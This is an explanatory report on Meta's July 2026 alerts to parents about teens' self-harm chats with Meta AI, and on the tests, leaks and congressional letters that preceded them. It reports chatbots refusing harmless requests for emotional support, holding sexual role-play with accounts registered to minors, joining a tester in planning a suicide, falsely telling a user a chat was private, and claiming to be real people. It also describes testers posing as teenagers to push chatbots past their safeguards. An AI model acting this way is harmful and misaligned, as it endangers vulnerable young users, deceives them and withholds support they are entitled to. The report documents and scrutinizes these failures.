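# Meta's July 2026 alerts to parents about teens' self-harm conversations with its AI, and the scrutiny that preceded them

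## The July 2026 alerts and how they work

On 16 July 2026, Meta began alerting some parents when a teenager's conversation with its chatbot, Meta AI, suggests a risk of suicide or self-harm. The alerts go only to parents who have linked their account to the teenager's through Meta's supervision tools. Meta's post *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress in Conversations* describes the alerts, along with a plan to contact emergency services, a review of the chatbot's answers by clinicians, and a stricter content setting for teenagers.

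The launch followed about fifteen months of pressure. Reporters and outside testers published findings about Meta's chatbots, members of Congress wrote letters, state attorneys general sent warnings, and the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, opened an inquiry. The pressure also included lawsuits and new laws on chatbots.

Parents and regulators asked Meta for different things, and an alert to a parent can meet one demand without meeting another. It warns the parent, but it doesn't give regulators internal records or, by itself, change what the chatbot writes to the teen. Which demands the alerts meet depends on exactly what Meta launched and for whom.

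### Chatbots, Teen Accounts and supervision

Meta AI is a general-purpose assistant that teenagers can use inside Instagram, Facebook and WhatsApp or in a separate Meta AI app. They can ask it about homework, clothes or a bad week. Meta's apps also offer AI characters, which are chatbots with personas that Meta or its users invented. Meta sets different rules for the assistant and the characters. Meta's *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens* (2025) described a plan to let parents block particular characters or turn off one-on-one chats with all of them, but the assistant would stay available whatever parents chose.

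The Pew Research Center surveyed US teenagers aged 13 to 17 in autumn 2025 and found that 64% used chatbots and about three in ten used them daily. One in five used Meta AI, compared with 59% who used OpenAI's ChatGPT. These figures cover every kind of use, so they do not show how many teenagers bring up suicide with a chatbot.

OpenAI decided before Meta did that parents should hear about such conversations. According to ABC News' *Meta says it will alert parents* (2026), OpenAI announced parental controls with notifications in 2025, and it uses software that estimates a user's age to give under-18s a more protected version of ChatGPT. Anthropic instead restricts its chatbot, Claude, to adults and disables accounts that show signs of belonging to a minor.

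Meta admits users from the age of 13 and puts those under 18 into Teen Accounts, which have default restrictions. One is a "13+" content setting, loosely modelled on film ratings, which also governs conversations with Meta AI. These restrictions depend on Meta knowing the user's age, and a teenager can enter a false birth date. *Strengthening Teen Accounts With New Safety Updates on Instagram and Facebook* (2026) described how Meta looks for such cases. Its software searches posts, comments, bios and captions for clues such as a birthday celebration or a mention of a school grade, and has begun to estimate age from photos and videos using general cues such as height or bone structure. Meta says this is not facial recognition because the software does not identify the person in the picture.

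A Teen Account produces an alert only if the parent has also set up supervision, which is optional and which both parent and teenager must accept, as APH Networks' *Instagram Will Alert Parents if Teens Repeatedly Search for Self-Harm*, a repost of CNET's reporting, explained. A supervising parent can see which accounts the teenager follows and can limit time on the app.

Since April 2026 such a parent has also been able to see which topics the teenager discussed with the chatbot in the past seven days, in a tab described in Meta's *Helping Parents Understand the Conversations Their Teens Are Having With AI* (2026). The topics are broad: School, Entertainment, Travel, and Health and Wellbeing. Tapping on Health and Wellbeing brings up narrower categories, including mental health, but no further detail. A teenager who asked how to sleep before an exam and a teenager in real danger could both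 show up as "mental health", and the July alerts are Meta's attempt to distinguish them.

### One conversation, step by step

Suppose a 16-year-old in Ohio, whose father supervises her Instagram account, writes to Meta AI in a way that suggests she is thinking about hurting herself.

What she sees first is the chatbot's reply. By Meta's account, Meta AI was already directing teenagers in this situation to crisis helplines before July, and encouraging them to reach out to a parent or another trusted adult, such as a counselor. None of that depends on supervision. For a teenager whose parents never set up supervision, the reply is all there is. (How reliably the chatbot has given such replies is another matter, and one that outside testers looked into.)

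Meanwhile, a second piece of software checks whether the chat warrants an alert. Meta calls it a dedicated AI system, and it relies on signals the company developed with experts. Meta's one example is a teenager making a clear reference to hurting themselves, "even if that reference is subtle". Presumably the meaning has to be clear, but the wording can be indirect. A list of keywords would miss a teenager who writes only that nobody will have to worry about her much longer, but a system that considers context might catch it.

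Meta does not mention a minimum number of messages needed to trigger an alert, so a single chat with its AI may be enough. Its older alerts for Instagram searches go out only when a teenager repeatedly searches for self-harm terms within a short time.

Meta promised to have a person review every chat its software flags before it sends an alert. When real cases are rare, even a fairly accurate detector produces mostly false alarms, and human review is the obvious way to weed them out. Meta has published no such figures, but suppose that 100 of 100,000 conversations point to a real risk, and that the software catches 90 of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would then flag 1,089 conversations, 999 of them wrongly. Sending all of them straight to parents would frighten about eleven families for every one it helped.

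Human reviewers see only the conversations that the software has flagged, so they can correct false alarms but not misses. In the invented example, the ten conversations that the software missed never reach a reviewer.

Meta has promised human review of all flagged chats "as we continue to improve our detection". This could be a commitment only for the early period, and Meta might relax it once it trusts the software more. The company has not said whether it will.

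The reviewer will often be unable to tell what the teenager meant, because teenagers joke, quote song lyrics, ask on behalf of a friend, or write stories for school. Meta's rule in these cases is to alert the parent, though it accepts that some alerts will go out when there is no real cause for concern. It calls this "the right starting point".

Such a rule rests on comparing two harms. Let *p* be the probability that the teenager is at risk, *M* the harm of staying silent when she is, and *F* the harm of alerting a parent when she is not. Sending the alert is better when *p* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *F*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *F* / (*F* + *M*). If a missed case is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the reviewer should send the alert at any probability above 1 in 21, or roughly 5%. A reviewer who follows that rule will correctly send many alerts about teenagers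 who are probably fine.

There are two reasons not to lower the threshold to zero. First, false alarms also do harm. Meta acknowledged that the alerts may distress parents, and a teenager whose joke sets off a family crisis is hurt too. Second, unnecessary notifications could make the whole system less useful, as Meta wrote of its search alerts in *New Alerts to Let Parents Know if Their Teen May Need Support* (2026). The same surely holds for chats. In the invented example, if reviewers judged 100 of the 999 false flags to be ambiguous and passed them on with the 90 real cases, slightly more than half of all alerts would concern a teenager who was not at risk. Whether that would be acceptable depends on what parents do with the alerts.

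The alert that the father in Ohio receives includes expert advice on how to raise the subject, but not his daughter's words. The Next Web's *Meta will alert parents to teens’ self-harm chats with its AI* (2026), citing CNET, reported that the notice leaves out the exact message. ConnectSafely's *Meta Expands AI Safety Features to Help Protect Teens at Risk* (2026) also said that parents do not get access to the full conversation. Larry Magid, who heads ConnectSafely, a nonprofit that advises families on online safety, defended the design as a balance between a teenager's privacy and a parent's need to know. He also wrote that he had advocated for the approach, so his support is not independent.

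Because the alert leaves out the teen's words, a parent learns that Meta thinks their teen may be at risk but can't tell whether the teen wrote one dark sentence or talked for an hour about wanting to die. The parent also can't check whether the reviewer misread a joke. They have to ask the teen, which is probably what Meta intends. The advice that accompanies the alert therefore matters, because the parent has to learn the details from that conversation.

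### What Meta has not disclosed

Meta's description covers the order of the steps. It leaves out nearly everything that would show how well they work:

- **Error rates.** Meta gives no figure for how many worrying conversations the software misses, or for how many of its flags turn out to be wrong. Without the first figure, nobody outside the company can estimate how often a supervised teenager in danger produces no alert.
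- **Review times.** An alert that arrives ten minutes after the message and one that arrives the next afternoon are different products. Meta commits to no time limit, and it does not say whether reviewers work through the night.
- **The reviewers.** Who they are, what training they have, whether they are Meta's own staff, and how much of a conversation they read are all unknown. They make the hardest judgment in the process, often about slang, in at least four countries.
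- **The number of alerts.** Meta has given no count of alerts sent. With such a count, and the number of supervised teenagers, it would be possible to see at least whether the alerts are rare events or routine ones.

Meta also hasn't published the exact signals that the software looks for, and there is a decent argument for keeping them secret, since a teenager who knew them could word a message to avoid an alert. That argument does not apply to the four items above. Publishing a count of alerts would not help anyone evade them, and Meta already publishes a yearly count of a related activity, its referrals to emergency services.

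It is also unclear whether teenagers learn that an alert has been sent. Before the search alerts began, Meta notified both parents and teenagers that they were coming. The July post mentions no such notice for the chat alerts. Advance notice might make teenagers more careful about what they confide to the chatbot, but without it they may feel that Meta tricked them if they find out later.

### Contacting emergency services

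The parent alert is for teenagers who may be at risk. Meta also announced that it is building the ability to contact emergency services when a conversation with Meta AI suggests that someone is at imminent risk of suicide.

This would reach more people than the alerts, because it would apply to adults as well as teenagers and nothing in Meta's description ties it to supervision. A 16-year-old whose parents have never heard of the supervision tools gets no benefit from parent alerts, but she could benefit from this. The threshold is higher, though, because imminent risk of suicide is a much narrower category than signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Most conversations that would justify alerting a parent would not justify sending the police or an ambulance.

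Meta already alerts emergency services when it becomes aware of a Facebook or Instagram post that suggests a credible risk of suicide. It made over 19,000 such referrals worldwide in 2025, which shows that it has working channels to first responders in at least some countries. The figure doesn't show how many of those people were in danger or how many the responders reached in time, and it includes no referrals based on chats with Meta AI. Risk may well be harder to detect in chats, because other people can see a post and report it, but no one else sees a conversation with a chatbot, so detection depends on software alone.

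Human reviewers have been reading flagged chats from supervised teenagers since July, but Meta has not explained what they do, beyond alerting the parent, when a chat shows immediate danger. In February Meta wrote that it would continue to alert emergency services when it becomes aware of anyone at imminent risk of physical harm. In July it said it was still building this step for Meta AI conversations.

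ConnectSafely noted at the launch that Meta had given no details of when or how it would deploy the emergency contact. Until Meta announces that the feature is running, it is best to treat it as a plan rather than a protection teenagers now have.

### The clinicians' review and the Limited Content setting

The announcement also covers the chatbot's own responses. Meta asked more than 75 clinicians who specialize in teenage mental health to review Meta AI's responses to hundreds of prompts about suicide and self-harm. They commented on whether each response was appropriate for a teenager, what worked well and how Meta could improve it. Meta says it is using the comments to, for example, have Meta AI acknowledge teenagers' feelings when it directs them to help and avoid shutting the conversation down too abruptly.

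The second example implies criticism of the chatbot's earlier behavior. A common way to make a chatbot safe on a dangerous subject is to have it give a helpline number and decline to continue. A teenager who has just disclosed suicidal thoughts for the first time can feel rejected by that response. The clinicians seem to have advised that, for safety, the chatbot should keep talking long enough to pass the teenager on to a person.

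Ji-yeon Lee, a psychologist whom Meta quoted in the announcement, praised the rigor of the process and noted that it covered follow-up and the wider context of a conversation as well as the first answer. That is encouraging, because the first answer is the easiest part to get right. But Meta published no results, and it did not disclose what share of the responses the clinicians found inappropriate, how far they agreed with one another, or whether they looked at the revised responses. The review is therefore evidence that Meta sought expert advice, but only weak evidence of how good the chatbot's answers now are. It also did not test the alerts, since the clinicians judged replies to prompts and not whether the detection software flags the right conversations.

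Meta also consults standing advisory groups on these subjects. In April it introduced the newest, the AI Wellbeing Expert Council, which combines members of three older groups (on suicide and self-harm, youth, and body image) with new members who have expertise in responsible and ethical AI.

In July 2026 Meta also extended Limited Content, a stricter setting that parents have to turn on, to Meta AI. The company had announced the setting for Instagram in October 2025. Under the default 13+ setting, Meta has trained Meta AI not to engage in sexual or romantic conversations with teenagers or give them recipes for alcoholic drinks. With Limited Content on, the chatbot will decline a broader range of prompts, though Meta has not listed the additional ones.

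Limited Content, the strictest setting, makes the chatbot decline more often. This may conflict with the clinicians' advice that the chatbot not end a conversation too soon when a teenager is in distress. The two are compatible if Limited Content does not affect conversations about suicide and self-harm, or if the chatbot declines in the gentler way the clinicians recommended. Meta has not said which is the case, which matters to parents who turn on the setting because their child is struggling.

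An alert probably does not depend on whether the chatbot answers. When Meta first promised the alerts in February, it referred to teenagers who attempt certain types of conversations with its AI, and the topics tab shows parents a subject even if Meta AI declined to discuss it.

### Which apps, which chatbots, which countries

Reports of the launch differ on where the alerts apply. Meta's own post mentions only parents who use Instagram's supervision tools, while 9to5Mac's *Meta AI can now alert parents when their teens discuss self-harm* listed Meta AI on Instagram, Facebook and Meta Horizon, the company's virtual reality platform. Both could be true if parents who supervise through Instagram also got alerts about chats elsewhere. But Meta's topics tab works app by app, so a parent looking at Instagram sees only what the teenager asked Meta AI there. The alerts may have started out the same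 way, so Meta's wording is the safer guide to what existed in July.

On 29 October 2026, Bell (2026) reported in Engadget's *Meta will now alert parents if teens 'repeatedly' search for self-harm content* that Meta was extending its search alerts to Facebook and would also notify parents about conversations with Meta AI. The same day, Scripps News' *Interactive* (2026) described the feature as spanning Instagram, Facebook and Meta AI. The Facebook search alerts were new, but the chat alerts already existed for parents who supervise a teenager on Instagram. Most likely, parents who supervise a teenager on Facebook now receive the chat alerts too.

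Meta has not promised alerts everywhere a teenager can talk to Meta AI. None of its posts about the alerts mention chats in WhatsApp or the separate Meta AI app, and its February promise covered "certain AI experiences". A teenager who asks Meta AI the same question in a different app may not trigger an alert, and a parent who has set up supervision on Instagram has no particular reason to suspect this.

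The alerts also seem not to cover AI characters, since the July post mentions only Meta AI. This gap matters little for now, because Meta announced in January 2026 that it would suspend teenagers' access to AI characters until a new version was ready. But if the characters return for teenagers and the alerts do not change, a teenager could tell a character about self-harm without a parent being alerted. Teenagers are arguably more likely to confide in a character with the personality of a friend than in Meta AI.

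The alerts launched first in the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and Canada. In Australia the measures cover only users aged 16 and 17, according to Capital Brief's *Meta rolls out self-harm alerts for teen accounts*. Australian law has required the main social media platforms to keep out under-16s since December 2025. Meta promised that supervising parents everywhere else would have the alerts by the end of 2026.

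By early December, a little under four weeks before its own deadline, Meta does not appear to have announced a worldwide release of the alerts for conversations with Meta AI. Meta wrote in a 13 August update that its alerts were now available to supervising parents globally, but it was referring to the alerts for Instagram searches.

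## What reporters and outside testers found in Meta's chatbots

The fifteen months of pressure on Meta began in April 2025, when newspaper reporters showed that its chatbots would hold sexual conversations with accounts registered to minors. Four months later, outside testers showed that Meta AI often failed users of teen accounts who wrote about killing themselves. Only the later finding bears directly on the parent alerts, which cover suicide and self-harm but not sexual conversations. But the sexual findings brought the first letters from Congress, and Meta raised an argument about test accounts in its replies that applies equally to the findings on suicide.

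### Sexual conversations with accounts registered to minors

The Wall Street Journal published *Meta’s ‘Digital Companions’ Will Talk Sex With Users* on 26 April 2025. Its reporters had learned that people inside Meta were worried about the protection of minors, and they spent several months testing the chatbots. According to Gülen's *Meta AI caught in unsafe conversations with underage users* (2025), they held hundreds of conversations, some with Meta AI and some with user-made characters. EMARKETER's *Meta’s AI companions will cross the line with teens, researchers find* described how the testers posed as 13- to 17-year-olds and let the conversations escalate to sexual topics to see whether the safeguards would hold.

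A chatbot using the voice of the wrestler and actor John Cena described a graphic sexual scene to a tester who claimed to be a 14-year-old girl. Meta had licensed several celebrity voices under contracts that restricted this kind of use, according to Fortune's *Meta changes AI chatbots after report* (2025). Before reporters contacted the company, staff in more than one department had reportedly warned that the chatbots could engage in "fantasy sex" with minors.

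A Meta spokesperson called the tests "so manufactured that it's not just fringe, it's hypothetical", according to Information Age's *Meta’s celebrity AI chatbots accused of sexting minors*. Meta still changed the product and barred Meta AI from sexual role-play with minors' accounts. The spokesperson presented this as a way to frustrate people who want to spend hours manipulating the chatbots.

Meta also said that sexual content made up 0.02% of the responses that under-18s received over 30 days from Meta AI and AI Studio, its tool for making characters, according to People of Color in Tech's *Meta’s AI Chatbots Can Have Sexually Explicit Conversations With Underage Users* (2025). That is one response in 5,000, but the figure is hard to interpret without the total number of responses. If teenagers received 100 million responses that month (an invented figure), 20,000 of them would have been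 sexual. The percentage also leaves out any sexual responses that Meta's software failed to classify as sexual.

Still, Meta's objection to the method had some merit, because testers who steer a conversation toward sex can show that a chatbot will follow but not how many real teenagers do the same. Senators were not persuaded and wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, three days after the story (letter on the website of Senator Blackburn's office, 2025).

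### The standards that Reuters published

The April tests did not show whether Meta had deliberately allowed such conversations or had tried and failed to prevent them. On 14 August 2025 Reuters published passages from an internal Meta document showing that the company had deliberately allowed some of them. The document, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", ran to more than 200 pages and set out what behavior staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training Meta's chatbots. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering teams and its chief ethicist had approved it, according to PPC Land, a marketing trade site that summarized the Reuters report.

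Under these standards a chatbot could "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". It could also describe a child as attractive, and one sample reply admired the body of a shirtless eight-year-old. It was not allowed to describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable. From this limit, the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, an advocacy group, inferred in its commentary *Meta’s AI Chatbot* that Meta accepted such descriptions of 13- to 17-year-olds. Meta says it has clear policies against content that sexualizes children. But the stated limit leaves open whether such descriptions were allowed for ages 13 to 17, when teenagers can use Meta's apps.

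The standards marked the limit of what was tolerable, and the document included a caveat that they did not necessarily describe ideal or preferable responses. Even so, a contractor rating a chatbot's replies would presumably not have marked a reply within that limit as a fault.

Meta confirmed the document was genuine. Its spokesman Andy Stone said the passages on romance with children were erroneous and inconsistent with company policy, and that Meta had removed them after Reuters asked about them. He also conceded that Meta had enforced the policies inconsistently. His description of the passages as erroneous is hard to reconcile with the fact that three departments and an ethicist approved the document, unless they did not read the examples closely, which is possible in a document of that length. Meta did not release the revised standards, so outsiders could not check what replaced the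 passages.

Meta had restricted sexual role-play for minors' accounts in April, but the passages on romance were apparently still in the standards in August. This may not have been a contradiction, since a company can ban explicit role-play and still permit romance short of it. Still, it suggests that the April fix addressed the behavior reporters had found and left related rules unchanged.

Current and former employees told Reuters that the standards reflected Meta's emphasis on getting people to use the chatbots more. Zuckerberg had reportedly scolded product managers for moving too cautiously and complained that safety restrictions had made the chatbots boring. The document alone does not provide this motive, which rests on the employees' account of private meetings.

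The Journal's tests recorded what the chatbots wrote to a few accounts, while the document Reuters obtained showed what Meta was prepared to let them write to anyone. Neither measured how often real children had such conversations, and the document's published passages about children dealt with romance and appearance rather than suicide. Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation the next day, and another group of senators sent Meta the questions that Senator Schatz's office (2025) posted on 19 August.

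### Failures over suicide and self-harm

On 28 August 2025, two weeks after the Reuters report, Common Sense Media (2025) released a risk assessment of Meta AI that is relevant to the alerts. The US nonprofit, which rates apps and media for families and lobbies on children's safety online, worked with clinicians at Stanford Medicine's Brainstorm Lab for Mental Health Innovation. The Washington Post covered the findings the same day.

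Adult testers used accounts that listed them as teenagers and talked to both the assistant and the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp, Facebook and the separate Meta AI app. They covered many dangers, including eating disorders, drugs, hate speech and sex, but the worst results concerned suicide. Common Sense Media reported in *Meta AI* that the chatbot sometimes gave no crisis resources even when a tester explicitly disclosed active self-harm. In one conversation, it joined the tester in planning a suicide.

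The most quoted figure comes from *Written Testimony of Robbie Torney* (Torney, 2025). Torney, who ran AI programs at Common Sense Media, told a Senate subcommittee that only about one in five conversations led to an appropriate crisis intervention, even when the testers' messages clearly concerned suicide or self-harm. These cases were easy to recognize because the messages had none of the hints or slang that make real teenagers hard to understand.

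Torney did not say how many test accounts or conversations the figure was based on, or how long the testing lasted. If four out of 20 conversations went well, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 8% to 42%, even if those conversations were a random sample. With 500 conversations and the same success rate, the range would shrink to roughly 17% to 24%. Both ranges are bad for a product that teenagers confide in, though not equally bad, and a later test could show improvement only against a precise baseline.

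The figure also depends on what counts as appropriate. In one exchange that Torney reproduced, a tester said they were about to kill themselves, and Meta AI urged them to talk to someone but gave no helpline or other crisis resource. Torney counted that as a failure. Most clinicians would probably agree, though a more lenient grader might have given partial credit.

In the same exchange, the tester asked whether the conversation was private, and the chatbot said it was. That answer was glib in 2025, but since July 2026 it would mislead a supervised teenager whose chat Meta's software had flagged, because a human reviewer may read the chat and Meta may alert a parent.

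Meta AI stores facts about users to personalize later chats, and it sometimes brought up suicide or eating disorders again unprompted. In the opinion column *Your Teen's AI Buddy Can Be a Danger* (Sultan, 2026), Torney described the chatbot as "remembering and planning harmful activities". For one test account, the stored facts were mostly about weight and hunger, and they left out that the girl it portrayed loved her sister and liked history class.

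The chatbot also refused harmless requests. Testers who asked for ordinary emotional support, or had questions about friendship and growing up, often got replies like "Sorry, I can't help". The assessment attributes this to Meta's reliance on keyword filters. Such filters would explain both errors, since they can block a harmless question that contains a forbidden word and miss a dangerous one that doesn't. However, the testers inferred this from the chatbot's behavior and could not see Meta's software.

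The assessment found no parental controls for these chats, so parents could neither monitor nor block them. Torney added that nobody could turn Meta AI off. Even if a parent was supervising the app, Meta gave them no way to find out if their teenager was using the chatbot to plan a suicide.

The testers found that Meta AI had become much better at filtering sexual content for teen accounts since the April fixes, though it still let some explicit role-play through and missed a tester's description of grooming by a teacher. Torney told senators that the problem "has not been fixed", but the assessment's description of it as not *entirely* fixed is fairer.

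Common Sense Media is an advocate as well as a tester. It launched a petition against Meta's AI companions the day it released its findings, and it wants laws that restrict such products for minors. It also chose which exchanges to publish. But Torney testified that the Washington Post had reviewed the tests and independently corroborated many of the results, which makes it unlikely that the findings reflect only a few chance replies.

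### Meta's reply and the September retest

Common Sense Media sent Meta its findings two business days before publication. Torney said that only Meta's crisis communications team got in touch, whereas other AI companies usually have their product safety staff respond. The complaint is about which team responded, since two days is too short to fix much.

Meta then said repeatedly that it had fixed the problems, according to Torney, and at the end of August it changed how its chatbots respond to teenagers. Torney told the senators that his researchers still got harmful responses from Meta AI on 12 September. Sultan said that a repeat of the tests the night before the hearing also found problems. It is unclear whether they were describing the same round of testing.

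This is good evidence that the fix was incomplete, but weaker evidence about suicide in particular, because the September exchange that Torney printed was about disordered eating. He also gave no new rate to compare with the earlier one in five, and a chatbot whose failure rate had fallen from four in five to one in five would still have produced examples for a hearing.

### What the testers wanted Meta to do

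Common Sense Media rated Meta AI an unacceptable risk and made six recommendations to the company:

- Remove access for everyone under 18 at once, until Meta has completely rebuilt the safety systems.
- Train the chatbot to put child protection ahead of engagement.
- Replace keyword filters with detection that takes account of context.
- Add mandatory cooling-off periods and human review for sensitive conversations.
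- Stop the chatbots from claiming to be real people, as some characters did when they told testers they had seen them in the school hallway.
- Give parents more control and oversight of any conversation a teenager has with the AI.

The first recommendation seems to conflict with the other five, because parents would have nothing to oversee if no teenager could use Meta AI. Common Sense Media probably meant the other five as features of a rebuilt system, not as fixes to a product that teenagers were still using.

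None of the six explicitly asks for alerts to parents. Torney's testimony comes closest. He discussed Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself in April 2025 after confiding in ChatGPT, and criticized OpenAI for having no mechanism to spot the danger and contact the family. He called the company's plan to build one "an important first step". He also wanted to limit under-18s' access to companion features and to chats about mental health, so he was not proposing alerts as a sufficient remedy.

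The recommendation on human review is similarly open-ended. It doesn't say who should review a conversation, how quickly, or what the reviewer should do next. A company could satisfy its wording by having a specialist step into the chat or a contractor read it the following week.

### The November 2025 assessment

The same group and the Stanford lab published a second assessment on 20 November 2025, this time of ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Meta AI. Klein (2025), in *Teens Should Steer Clear of Using AI Chatbots for Mental Health*, reported that the work took four months and thousands of interactions. The testers used teen accounts and turned on parental controls where these were available.

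The design was better than August's, or at least better documented. Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025) describes two kinds of test. In one, a tester sent a single clear message. In the other, the tester held an extended conversation in which symptoms emerged gradually and indirectly, using scenarios that drew on the psychiatrists' experience with patients. The researchers graded replies on safety and helpfulness, across conditions ranging from anxiety to psychosis.

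The chatbots, including Meta AI, had improved significantly at responding to single, explicit messages about suicide. They generally took the statement seriously, gave a crisis line and encouraged the user to reach a trusted adult. This is the best outside evidence that something at Meta had improved since August, but it doesn't show by how much, because the assessment gives no new figure for Meta AI to compare with the one in five.

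The chatbots did much worse in long conversations. All four missed warning signs spread over several messages, and their safeguards weakened as a conversation went on. ChatGPT gave a crisis line and advised telling an adult when a tester stated self-harm outright, but it recommended skin-care products when a tester described similar behavior in vaguer words during a longer chat.

Meta AI's own failures in November involved other conditions. When one tester hinted at an eating disorder, Meta AI recognized the sign but dropped the subject after the tester blamed an upset stomach. Another tester described being unable to study, do chores or talk to people, and the chatbot endorsed a plan to leave school for a semester and asked where the tester would go first. A third reported hearing divine voices from shadows, and the chatbot discussed with them how to patent an imaginary invention.

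Torney had suggested in September that safeguards fade in long chats because the growing conversation history crowds the safety instructions out of the model's working memory. The November assessment suggests another explanation, that companies trained the models on obvious prompts, which taught them to handle those prompts but not subtler ones. A company could address the first problem by repeating the instructions, but would need harder training examples for the second. The testers could not see inside the models to tell which explanation was right. The weakness isn't equally bad in every chatbot. Claude, which is open only to adults, was better than the others at connecting scattered signs and continuing to express concern, although the testers did not consider it safe for teenagers either.

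A Meta spokesperson told Klein that the tests came before important updates to make AI safer for teenagers, and that Meta's AIs were trained to avoid age-inappropriate discussions of self-harm and to connect teenagers with expert help. The objection about timing may be right for some of the tests, since they ran over four months. But the statement about training concerns an area where the testers had already found improvement, and it doesn't address the failures in long conversations.

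Common Sense Media also changed its recommendations. In *Major AI Chatbots Unsafe for Teen Mental Health Support* (2025), it asked companies to stop their chatbots' responses from getting worse in long conversations, to disclose the AI's limits repeatedly, and to address teenagers' other mental health conditions as well as suicide. Otherwise, it said, companies should disable mental health support for teenagers.

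Torney had told the Senate that it was "false and cynical" to argue that refusing to discuss mental health could harm a teenager, but the clinicians who later advised Meta did not want the chatbot to shut such conversations down too abruptly. Common Sense Media had itself faulted Meta AI in August for brushing off teenagers who wanted support. The two positions are closer if the alternative to a long chat is a quick and warm handover to a person, as the November assessment recommends. Nobody has tested how many messages a handover should take with teenagers in distress, and it would be difficult to do so ethically.

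The November assessment excluded parental notifications, so it did not measure how well an alert would have worked. Software that decides whether to notify a parent can, in principle, catch what the chatbot misses, especially if it reads the whole conversation at once. Meta has not disclosed whether its software reads conversations this way. An alert system would need to catch the kind of hints that the chatbots missed in November.

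### Tests in 2026

The most prominent outside test of Meta AI in 2026 was about violence. The Centre for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, and CNN tested ten popular chatbots using accounts for 13-year-olds in the United States and Ireland, and analyzed more than 700 responses. IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests* reported in March that eight of the ten helped the supposed teenagers plan violent attacks, and that Meta AI and Perplexity, an AI search engine, did so in virtually every interaction. These results may not carry over to conversations about suicide, especially if Meta had spent months working on those, but they are hard to reconcile with any general claim that Meta AI had become safe for young users.

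No outside group appears to have repeated the August 2025 tests of Meta AI on suicide and self-harm since the alerts began, or to have published a test of the alerts. Meta described a review by clinicians in its July announcement, but the company ran that review itself and gave no results.

Such a test is feasible, because the same organization has run one on a competitor. In October 2026 the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* covered OpenAI's alerts to parents as well as the chatbot's replies. Testers at the institute, which is part of Common Sense Media, explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's account, and no alert arrived. Meta's alerts run on different software and add a human reviewer, so they may do better, but the result is a reason not to assume that an alert works because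 a company has announced it.

### What adults posing as teenagers can show

Nearly all of this evidence comes from adults pretending to be children. Meta complained that the Journal's tests of this kind were manufactured, and the same complaint would apply to the other tests.

However, WIRED found that Meta itself had hundreds of contractors pose as minors to test ChatGPT, Gemini and Character.AI, a service for chatting with AI characters. They opened accounts with false birth dates, sent prompts about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs, and copied the answers into spreadsheets. One round in August 2025 involved more than 45,000 prompts, according to The Decoder's *Meta secretly tested ChatGPT, Gemini, and Character.AI*, and the project was still running in April 2026. Meta defended the project as safety benchmarking, Ticong (2026) reported in *Meta Tested ChatGPT, Gemini on High-Risk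 Teen Prompts*.

This isn't quite hypocrisy, because Meta had objected to people who spend hours pushing a chatbot toward extreme responses, and copying a prompt into a spreadsheet is much less aggressive. But Meta presumably thought such answers revealed something about a product, since it collected tens of thousands of them from fake teen accounts. The method also has its own bias, because chatbots do best on isolated prompts.

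One exchange with a test account is enough to show that a live product, with its teen settings on, will produce a certain reply, but not that the reply hurt anyone. The AI Incident Database's *Meta AI on Instagram Reportedly Facilitated Suicide and Eating Disorder Roleplay* notes that its record of the August findings rests on structured testing, not on confirmed harm to an identified user. Reuters did report a death connected with a Meta character. A cognitively impaired 76-year-old man had a fatal fall in March 2025 on his way to meet "Big sis Billie", a chatbot that had assured him she was real. That case involved an adult and a supposed romance, so it is weak evidence of how Meta AI treats a suicidal teenager.

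Meta and the outside testers reported different kinds of failure rate. Meta's 0.02% figure for sexual content is an overall rate, while the testers estimated how often a chatbot responds badly once a conversation turns to suicide or self-harm. A parent whose child is in trouble needs to know the second rate, which can be high even when the overall rate is low. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 of teenagers' conversations turn to suicide or self-harm, and that the chatbot responds badly in 80% of those, in line with the August tests. Failures would then make up 0.08% of all teenagers' conversations, and a company could truthfully report that 99.92% were free of them.

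Even as an estimate of *q*, a test result can be too high or too low. Adults may push harder than a teenager would, or invent a teenager who states everything plainly, which is easier for the chatbot to handle. Real teenagers raise a subject tentatively, use slang that a 35-year-old researcher doesn't know, and come back over weeks. Testers also register as teenagers and get Meta's teen protections, while a 14-year-old who entered a false birth date may be talking to the adult version. In this respect, the tests probably make Meta's chatbots look safer than they are.

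Researchers can't ask suicidal teenagers to try out a chatbot, so outside testing will always have these gaps. Meta could fill most of them from its own records of what real teenagers wrote to Meta AI and how it replied. When Hawley opened his investigation in August 2025, he asked for incident reports, risk reviews and every version of the standards.

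## What Congress and the Federal Trade Commission demanded

Between 15 August and 18 September 2025, senators sent Meta four letters about its chatbots, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered it to answer a long list of questions. The letters could embarrass Meta but were not legally binding. The FTC's order was binding, but it could only require Meta to provide information. Congress would have had to pass a law to make Meta change the chatbot or alert parents, and it had not done so by early December 2026.

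### Senator Hawley's demand for documents

On 15 August 2025, the day after Reuters published Meta's internal chatbot standards, Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation and told Zuckerberg to preserve all relevant records. Hawley, a Missouri Republican, chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee's Subcommittee on Crime and Counterterrorism. Hawley (2025) wrote that he would look into whether Meta's AI products enabled criminal harm to children and whether the company had misled the public or regulators about its safeguards. He gave Meta until 19 September to produce documents.

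His list began with every draft and version of the standards. The requests that matter more for judging the alerts were for incident logs, safety reviews and red-team reports (records of deliberate attempts to make a chatbot misbehave) on dangers including self-harm. He also asked for the specifications of Meta's classifiers, the software that sorts messages by risk, along with their "known gaps/exceptions". These documents could have shown how often Meta's own staff saw the chatbot mishandle conversations about self-harm, which outside testers could only estimate.

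Hawley also demanded drafts of what Meta had told users, Congress and the FTC about protecting minors, and a record of who had decided to revise the standards. All of these demands concerned what Meta already knew and had already done, so Meta could comply without changing the product, and new features such as the alerts would not satisfy them.

A court cannot enforce a request made in a subcommittee chair's letter unless the Senate backs it with a subpoena.

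### The ten senators' ninth question

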